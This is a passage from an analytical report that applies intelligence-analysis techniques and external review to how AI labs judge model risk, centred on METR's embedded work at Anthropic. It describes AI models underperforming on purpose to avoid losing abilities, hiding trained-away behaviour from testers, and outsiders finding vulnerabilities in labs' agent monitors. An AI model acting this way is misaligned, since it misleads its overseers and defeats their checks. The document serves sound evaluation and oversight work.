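Richards Heuer set out the best-known technique in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought that analysts favour evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and that a written procedure could counteract this. The techniques were mostly optional until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Inquiries blamed both failures largely on the intelligence agencies, and in 2004 Congress demanded stricter standards of analysis.

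The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007, which requires reports to be objective, politically independent, timely and well reasoned. It lists nine standards for good reasoning. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also address the reader's needs, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate, and use visuals where they help. The directive also defines probability words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%.

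ICD 203 sets standards for the finished report and leaves analysts some freedom in how they meet them. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out that the directive relies on three assumptions: that different reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that high scores indicate good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments supported the first two, at least for reviewers with some training, but did not test whether the standards improve accuracy.

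Better analysis might not have prevented the Iraq failure. Marcoci and colleagues recount that the only American intelligence official to have met Curveball raised doubts about him with the CIA, and that a CIA official replied that the war was going to happen regardless of what Curveball had said. Analytic techniques are of little help to people who think their findings won't affect the decision.

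### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's technique is called analysis of competing hypotheses. Suppose a lab wants to know why a new model scored low on a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon. The model may lack the ability, the test may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research reported in 2024 that some models deliberately gave wrong answers on arithmetic tests after reading that high scores would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities.

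The analyst lists these hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Working row by row makes the analyst consider every hypothesis before moving to the next piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Lacks the ability | Test failed to bring it out | Underperformed on purpose |
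|---|---|---|---|
| The low score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better prompts and tools barely raise the score | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Training on a few correct solutions raises it sharply | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| The score rises when the same tasks look like routine work | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The low score fits all three hypotheses because each is an explanation of it. The score rules out a model that has the ability and showed it, but it can't help the lab choose among the three, so the analyst deletes that row.

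The other rows show results the lab might get from further tests, and these do help to distinguish between the explanations. If experts with better prompts and tools can't raise the score, a poor test becomes a less likely explanation. Training on a few correct solutions helps to distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples often restored the ability. A model that lacked a difficult skill would be unlikely to learn it from so few examples. The last row compares the model's effort when it detects signs of a test with its effort when it doesn't.

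Next, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypotheses from least to most contradicted. The least contradicted here is deliberate underperformance. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful pieces of evidence, reports on all the hypotheses, and lists future observations that would change the conclusion.

The method has some obvious weaknesses. It treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, whereas a model could score low partly because the test was poor and partly because it wasn't trying. The National Academies note the objection that it gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. Suppose staff begin with a 70% chance that the model lacks the ability, 25% that the test was poor, and 5% that the model underperformed on purpose. Better prompts and tools then barely raise the score. That result had a 30% chance of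 occurring if the test was poor and a 90% chance under either of the other hypotheses. Multiplying gives:

- lacks the ability: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, which is 84% of the total
- poor test: 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, or 10%
- underperformed on purpose: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, or 6%

Under Heuer's method, this result would count against the hypothesis that the test is poor and leave the other two hypotheses tied, although one is 14 times as likely as the other.

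The ratings are also crude. Suppose five findings count mildly against one hypothesis and three findings count somewhat more strongly against another. An analyst who rates the stronger findings −2 gets totals of −5 and −6. A colleague who saves −2 for extreme cases rates them −1 and gets −5 and −3. They agree about every finding but rank the hypotheses in opposite order.

### Checking assumptions and imagining failure

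A key assumptions check is simpler. Analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask how good the evidence for each assumption is. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each assumption, the CIA paper covers the evidence for and against it, gaps in that evidence, what would follow if it was wrong, and any signs that it had once been right but no longer was.

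A similar check at Anthropic might have revealed that its weapons filters were missing the contractors' chats, but only if someone had recognised that the filters' coverage was an assumption and had been able to look at the traffic.

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure before anyone discusses them. This gives people permission to voice doubts, and writing separately may bring out facts that only one member knows. But a longer list of possible failures, or less confidence in the plan, is an improvement only if the team started out overconfident.

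### Trials with analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques mainly because they seemed sensible. RAND researchers who interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work. Artner and colleagues then reviewed 63 intelligence products, 18 of which explicitly used a technique. They judged that these 18 considered a broader range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

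This pilot study relied on the reviewers' opinions of quality and did not check which forecasts came true. The reviewers also thought some papers written without any technique were outstanding. Many of the analysts interviewed said the techniques took too long, though supporters replied that using them early could save time in editing.

Experiments can measure accuracy more directly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took their organisation's usual half-day course in Heuer's method and then had to use it. The others could use any approach they liked.

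All participants had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, from 5% to 45%, and had 12 clues about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. From this information, the researchers could calculate that the man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance.

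| Measure | Used Heuer's method | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which clues were most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the size of each tribe | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own preceding analysis | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

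The last two figures in the right-hand column leave out analysts whose answers the researchers couldn't assess. The method made analysts more thorough, but it didn't help them find the right answer. The trained analysts were also much less likely to use the tribes' sizes, a type of information the method has no step for. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested the method as people use it after a short course, and can't show how well it would work if they followed every step.

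The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the group using Heuer's method and 154% in the other group. The average error was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it. Both differences could be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that the method does harm. The analysts using the method rated the usefulness of the clues far more accurately, but those who rated the clues best were hardly any more accurate about the tribes. The method apparently helped analysts see which evidence mattered but didn't help them combine it.

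Defenders of the method could fairly object that real problems rarely come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why it would do better on murkier problems. This reply is too quick, because the task gave everyone the four hypotheses and so couldn't test whether the method helps people think of them. In a lab, the most valuable step might be thinking of the possibility of deliberate underperformance in the first place.

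Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used more realistic evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases with vague probability words and informants of varying reliability. People using Heuer's method were no more consistent than people using no technique. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, users of the method tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. A lab could make the same mistake by giving a model three tests with the same weak prompts and treating the three low scores as independent evidence.

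Martha Whitesmith tested the version of the method that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence agencies. It had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on people's tendency to weigh information differently depending on when they read it. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book, combines earlier studies and finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other work. If they don't, the test results may also apply to AI labs.

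Some older studies were more favourable. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 but had little effect in the other. A later experiment found that Heuer's method reduced confirmation bias only in people without a professional intelligence background, but with just 24 participants it can't establish much.

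### Rigour and accuracy

Careful work may still be useful. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide tested the assumption that Marcoci and colleagues had left open, in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025). They scored 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces on seven of the ICD 203 standards. Each standard was worth up to three points, and the average report got 8.2 out of 21. They then checked whether the forecast events had happened.

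More rigorous reports tended to contain more accurate probabilities, with a correlation of −0.36 between rigour and the Brier score, on which lower is better. The difference was clearer when forecasts were judged only on whether they were on the right side of 50%. The effect size implies that if you picked one successful and one failed report at random, the successful one would have the higher rigour score about three times in four.

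Forecasts of around 50% also came from less rigorous reports than successful forecasts did. If these forecasts had reflected real uncertainty, about half of the events should have happened, but only 28% did. Some trainees probably chose 50% because they hadn't worked out an answer. A lab might therefore look more closely at its evaluators' reasoning whenever they put the probability of a danger at around 50%.

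The study can't show that rigour caused the accuracy, since more able trainees may have both written better reports and made better forecasts. The raters may also have remembered how some of the events turned out, which could have affected the scores they gave. All the trainees had learned structured techniques, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. The standard closest to Heuer's method, considering alternatives, did not correlate significantly with the Brier score.

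### Correcting and averaging probabilities

In these experiments, rescaling probabilities to add up to 100% did more for accuracy than the techniques did. Suppose an evaluator assigns probabilities of 70%, 40% and 30% to the three explanations for the model's low score. These add up to 140%, but they should add up to 100% if exactly one explanation is right. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 50%, 29% and 21%.

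In the tribe experiment, the researchers used a similar correction that changed the four probabilities as little as possible while making them add up to 100%. This cut the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people, so even a small lab team could benefit.

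Part of the improvement arose only because averaging removes extreme guesses. When the researchers averaged random numbers instead of analysts' answers, the error fell by a similar amount. But averaging more analysts also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging more random numbers did not, so the analysts had some real knowledge that averaging helped reveal.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, again found large gains from correcting and averaging probabilities. Heuer's method made people's probabilities less consistent with each other, and neither it nor a technique based on Bayes' rule improved accuracy. Averaged answers were less accurate after people used Heuer's method than before. Correcting and averaging would fit well with the forecasting tournaments that labs could run internally.

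However, averaging wouldn't solve a hidden profile, because it can't reveal a fact that people have kept to themselves. Correcting an evaluator's numbers also doesn't help if the evaluator never heard about a crucial test.

Training may also help people reason with probabilities. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief instruction in organising information. Their probability estimates then became more consistent and closer to the results of Bayes' rule. The share of analysts who chose the hypothesis they had called more probable in every problem rose from 53% to 83%. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, because the same people did similar problems twice.

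### The dispute over the techniques

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made the broadest criticism in 2018, arguing that the techniques are designed to counter one error, with no check on whether the analyst is making the opposite one. An exercise that encourages doubt should help an overconfident analyst but could make a cautious analyst's judgment worse. This worry is realistic because the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were already too cautious. At a lab, endless searching for alternatives could lead evaluators to rate every danger as about 50% likely.

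They also argued that splitting a problem into many small judgments can add random error, because people make each judgment inconsistently. The tribe experiment supports this, since only one of the 25 analysts using Heuer's method applied the rating scale consistently. Putting such judgments into a table as numbers can make them look more objective than they are.

Defenders of the techniques put less emphasis on accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the main benefit is reasoning that other people can follow, challenge and review later, even if accuracy improves only modestly. Gustafson thinks this discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose adding forecasting methods to the existing techniques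 rather than replacing them.

The argument from transparency is good, but it depends on the written record reflecting how people reached their conclusions. In the tribe experiment, more than a third of the analysts using Heuer's method reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. But the researchers could see the mismatch only because the analysts had written their tables down. A lab could use such a table to find disagreements and missing evidence, and rely on averaged probabilities for the estimate itself.

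### Similar practices at AI labs

Labs already have several practices that resemble these techniques. For example, their capability thresholds work somewhat like the lists of warning signs that intelligence analysts draw up in advance. Fixing a threshold before a test makes it harder for staff to decide afterwards that an alarming result was acceptable. But staff can't tell from the threshold alone why a model scored below it.

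Labs less often put numbers on their overall risk ratings. It would help to define phrases such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", as ICD 203 does for its own terms, provided everyone used the same definitions. The Dutch armed forces, for example, define "likely" as 60% to 90%, which is higher than the American range. Stated probabilities would be clearer still, and the lab could average them and later score them for accuracy.

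The closest counterpart to a structured technique is the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which ones the conclusion depends on. Companies have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report is an early example in AI, and OpenAI's proposed documentation for training runs would be another.

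Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four main arguments that a safety case for an AI system could use: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. An argument from inability often depends on low test scores, so a lab would have to rule out both a poor test and deliberate underperformance by the system as explanations for those scores.

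A safety case also has a weakness that Heuer's method was meant to correct, because its writers start from the conclusion they want to support. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and preparing the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring each safety case to include the best rival explanation for every important result and the evidence against it.

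Secrecy limits all of these methods, because analysts can't weigh evidence they aren't allowed to see. An outside evaluator who can only question the model through its ordinary interface could fill in only the first two rows of the table about the low score, and those rows fit inability and deliberate underperformance equally well. Testing whether a few training examples raise the score requires permission to train the model, and a lab may refuse because of the risk of theft or misuse. An employee without clearance for the project would have the same problem.

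Secrecy can also make shared evidence hard to judge. Of the seven standards that Manger and van der Weide applied to the Dutch reports, describing sources and methods got the lowest average score, 0.65 out of 3. They suggest that this was partly because intelligence staff conceal details of their sources for security. Readers face a similar problem when a lab reports a model's low score but not the number of attempts, the tools, or whether the model had its usual refusals.

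Labs can sometimes share the structure of an analysis more widely than its contents. Evaluators could circulate a table that lists every relevant test, who holds its result, and which explanations that result could rule out, but omits dangerous details. People on other teams could then point out a missing test or an untested assumption. Someone with access to all the results would still need to fill in the table and be willing to report an answer the lab didn't want.

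## External reviewers working under confidentiality

A lab can show unpublished evidence to outside reviewers who promise to keep it secret. They may catch mistakes that the lab's own staff miss, and they have no shares in the company or career there to protect. But the public still can't see the evidence, so it has to decide how far to trust the reviewers instead of the lab. That depends on what the lab lets them see and publish, and on whether they are willing to embarrass the lab.

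### Degrees of access

Reviewers need access to the model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately because a lab can give reviewers plenty of one and little of another.

With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further. An evaluator with only black-box access therefore can't use further training to look for a hidden ability.

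Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The middle level adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. The highest gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They intend the levels to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

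External reviewers often have little time. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 business days, long enough for evaluators to design tests for the particular model and rerun any that go wrong.

Two evaluations of Anthropic's models show that information from the developer can add a lot to testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with only a little extra information from the company. The model did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview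 with a staff member. This gave METR a much broader picture, but most of the information came from Anthropic, the company whose model it was evaluating.

A reviewer can also check a lab's reasoning without testing the model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using some non-public material, and agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Part of the case was a survey of the model's users that had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

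This is a good example of what outside review can do. METR thought Anthropic's staff had reached the right conclusion, but their survey evidence didn't support it. If the company had relied on the same kind of survey for a more dangerous model, its conclusion could easily have been wrong.

Outside assessors get the closest access as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and another, working with someone from Redwood Research, found more at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the OpenAI vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR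 has not verified this.

These exercises are stronger evidence for outside review than any opinion about a risk rating, because a company can reproduce a vulnerability and confirm that its staff missed it. It is unclear whether the outsiders succeeded because they thought differently or only because they spent three weeks looking, which no one had done before.

More access also brings risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several labs could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and design. Every evaluator who holds secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

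### Reviewing models before they are finished

Most outside testing happens shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), as METR had, that this can be too late. If a lab uses an unreleased model to build its successor, the lab's abilities could grow quickly, and it could gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed. Apollo therefore wanted labs to extend their safety policies and oversight to internal use of their models.

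Testing the final version of a model may also fail to show whether training removed a bad behaviour or only taught the model to hide it from testers. An evaluator who could examine earlier versions and the training records would have a better chance of telling which.

Proposals from 2026 try to describe what deeper review would involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that could detect deception by the company. These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels describe how much access an evaluator has. An evaluator with excellent access could still give little assurance, for example by relying on unchecked figures from the lab.

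Cotra (2026), who works at the external reviewer METR, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and labs rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and the company announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. The company hopes instead that evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

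Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

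These terms are stricter on the company than the ones it had used before, as the table shows.

| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, plus information from the company | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it |
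| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
| Terms announced on 15 October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions |

A company's rights over publication can affect a review even if the company never uses them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during its review. That is reassuring, but reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and nobody outside METR could see whether that happened here.

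### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

METR's largest study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how far the result applies to broader, messier work.

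The estimate draws partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR also thought the earlier period might have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later progress look faster than it was.

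METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In informal polls discussed in the study, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher may write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run. The staff could be right about their own work, but anyone who judged the whole company's pace from their experience would greatly overestimate it.

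### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks.

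Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to AI development accelerating further over the next year. Someone deciding whether to slow that development would want to know how hard METR looked for obstacles and what it considered, but much of that is secret. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

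Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also admitted the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. This argument is serious because, if Anthropic has found ways to make AI improve twice as fast, publishing them might help every other lab do the same, which would work against the purpose of a safety review.

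It is still hard to know how far to trust METR's reading of the secret evidence. Internal measures of training are probably better evidence than public benchmarks, so METR had good reason to give them more weight. But the secrecy heuristic would have had the same effect, and readers can't tell how much of the extra weight the evidence deserved. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Pedersen and Jansen found that analysts favoured secret information in complicated cases like this.

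The redactions caused less trouble in 2025. METR saw both the full and the redacted versions of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, and judged the redactions justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The subject may explain the difference, since an argument that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer contains fewer trade secrets than an account of how the developer is speeding up.

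The November assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, which allow only narrow redactions. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, so it shows what can happen under a broad right to redact. The next report will be a better test of the new terms, particularly if METR wants to publish something the company considers both commercially sensitive and important for safety.

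### Public and private versions of the August risk report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic considered whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross a warning threshold. Under the policy that took effect that July, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had updated the threshold since its February report, so the two reports apply different standards.

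In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

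Suppose the central estimate was 1.9, with a typical error of 0.2 in either direction. There would then be about a 31% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat, but few people who read "not yet" in the public version would guess that the chance was close to a quarter. The public version did acknowledge growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

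METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagrees about the threshold, which it says the models had plausibly already crossed. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. Models could cross it while they were still too weak, or the company's safeguards too strong, for a catastrophe to be likely.

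The disagreement is also smaller than it may seem, since both METR and the private version treated a factor above two as plausible. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison period. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 9 points a year on average between March 2024 and October 2025, but by 10 points a year during the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much. Progress at 1.9 times the average would be about 17 points a year, which is only 1.7 times the fastest rate. The estimate also depends on how much of the increase is due to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, so "not yet by a factor of 2" could be literally true of AI's effect even in October.

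This case gives little support to the idea that secrecy made Anthropic's staff misjudge the risk. They were candid in private about their uncertainty, and an outside reviewer who saw much of the same evidence came to a similar view. The failure was in giving the public a more confident conclusion than the staff held. An outsider who had only the public report would have been wrong about what Anthropic believed and how fast its research was going.

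However, METR's agreement does not independently confirm everything in the report. METR used Anthropic's data, and it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic had misunderstood its models in a way that the data didn't reveal, METR would probably have made the same mistake.

METR's review was also slow, appearing on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. That week Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. When progress is this fast, readers can learn little about a lab's current models from a review of its position in July, even if the review is quite accurate.

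### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

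Having several assessors makes it less likely that one captured or mistaken organisation decides what the public hears. It could also recreate the hidden profile, with each assessor seeing worrying evidence in its own area and assuming that the rest looks fine. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to let the assessors share confidential findings with one another, and someone would need to be responsible for reviewing all four sets of findings together.

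An external reviewer that works with several labs may be the only party able to check a lab's argument that its model adds little danger because rivals have similar ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

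Other labs have also promised outside review. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies also choose their own auditors and could pick lenient ones.

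### Can reviewers stay independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is nothing like those supervisors. Its most serious objection concerns METR's social ties to the labs. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it applied that standard.

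They also have financial ties, though less direct ones. METR takes no payment from labs, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR gets free use of their models, which labs sell to everyone else. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

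METR had about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, and Anthropic has thousands. Since August, METR has had commitments of around $71 million for this and other work, so it can hire more people. But how many it needs depends on the task. Two or three people can study one question well in eleven weeks, as METR did with research speed, but they can't watch a large company for rule-breaking. That is closer to what Amodei promised when he said evaluators would verify that labs were following their safety commitments.

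Gyges also objected that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and the November assessment supports this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Perhaps it had a good reason, but a bank couldn't cancel an examiner's question. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

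METR disclosed another conflict in the same assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but AI safety is a small field in which a lab is often the best-paying employer, so labs will keep making evaluators such offers. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined, and labs and evaluators could agree to a similar rule.

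METR's published record doesn't suggest that it has been captured. It said the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate, disputed the August report's view of the threshold, and made the redactions prominent. These criticisms did the company little harm, though, since METR agreed each time that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop using a valuable model.

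Readers can allow for possible bias by giving more weight to a reviewer's criticism than to its praise. Suppose a reader thinks a lab's risk rating is 70% likely to be right. If a strict reviewer endorses 90% of correct ratings and 30% of wrong ones, its endorsement should raise the reader's estimate to about 88%. If a lenient reviewer endorses 95% of correct ratings and 80% of wrong ones, its endorsement should raise the estimate only to about 73%, but its objection should lower it to about 37%. If Gyges is right about METR, we learn little from METR's agreement that the risk was low, but its complaints about the evidence deserve close attention.

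### What happened with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with banking is less favorable than he may have intended, because even bank examiners with legal powers have often deferred to the banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found a culture in which staff avoided conflict and deferred to the banks. One staff member told him that he had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

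The New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012. She later said the Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations, and in excerpts released in 2014, some colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank.

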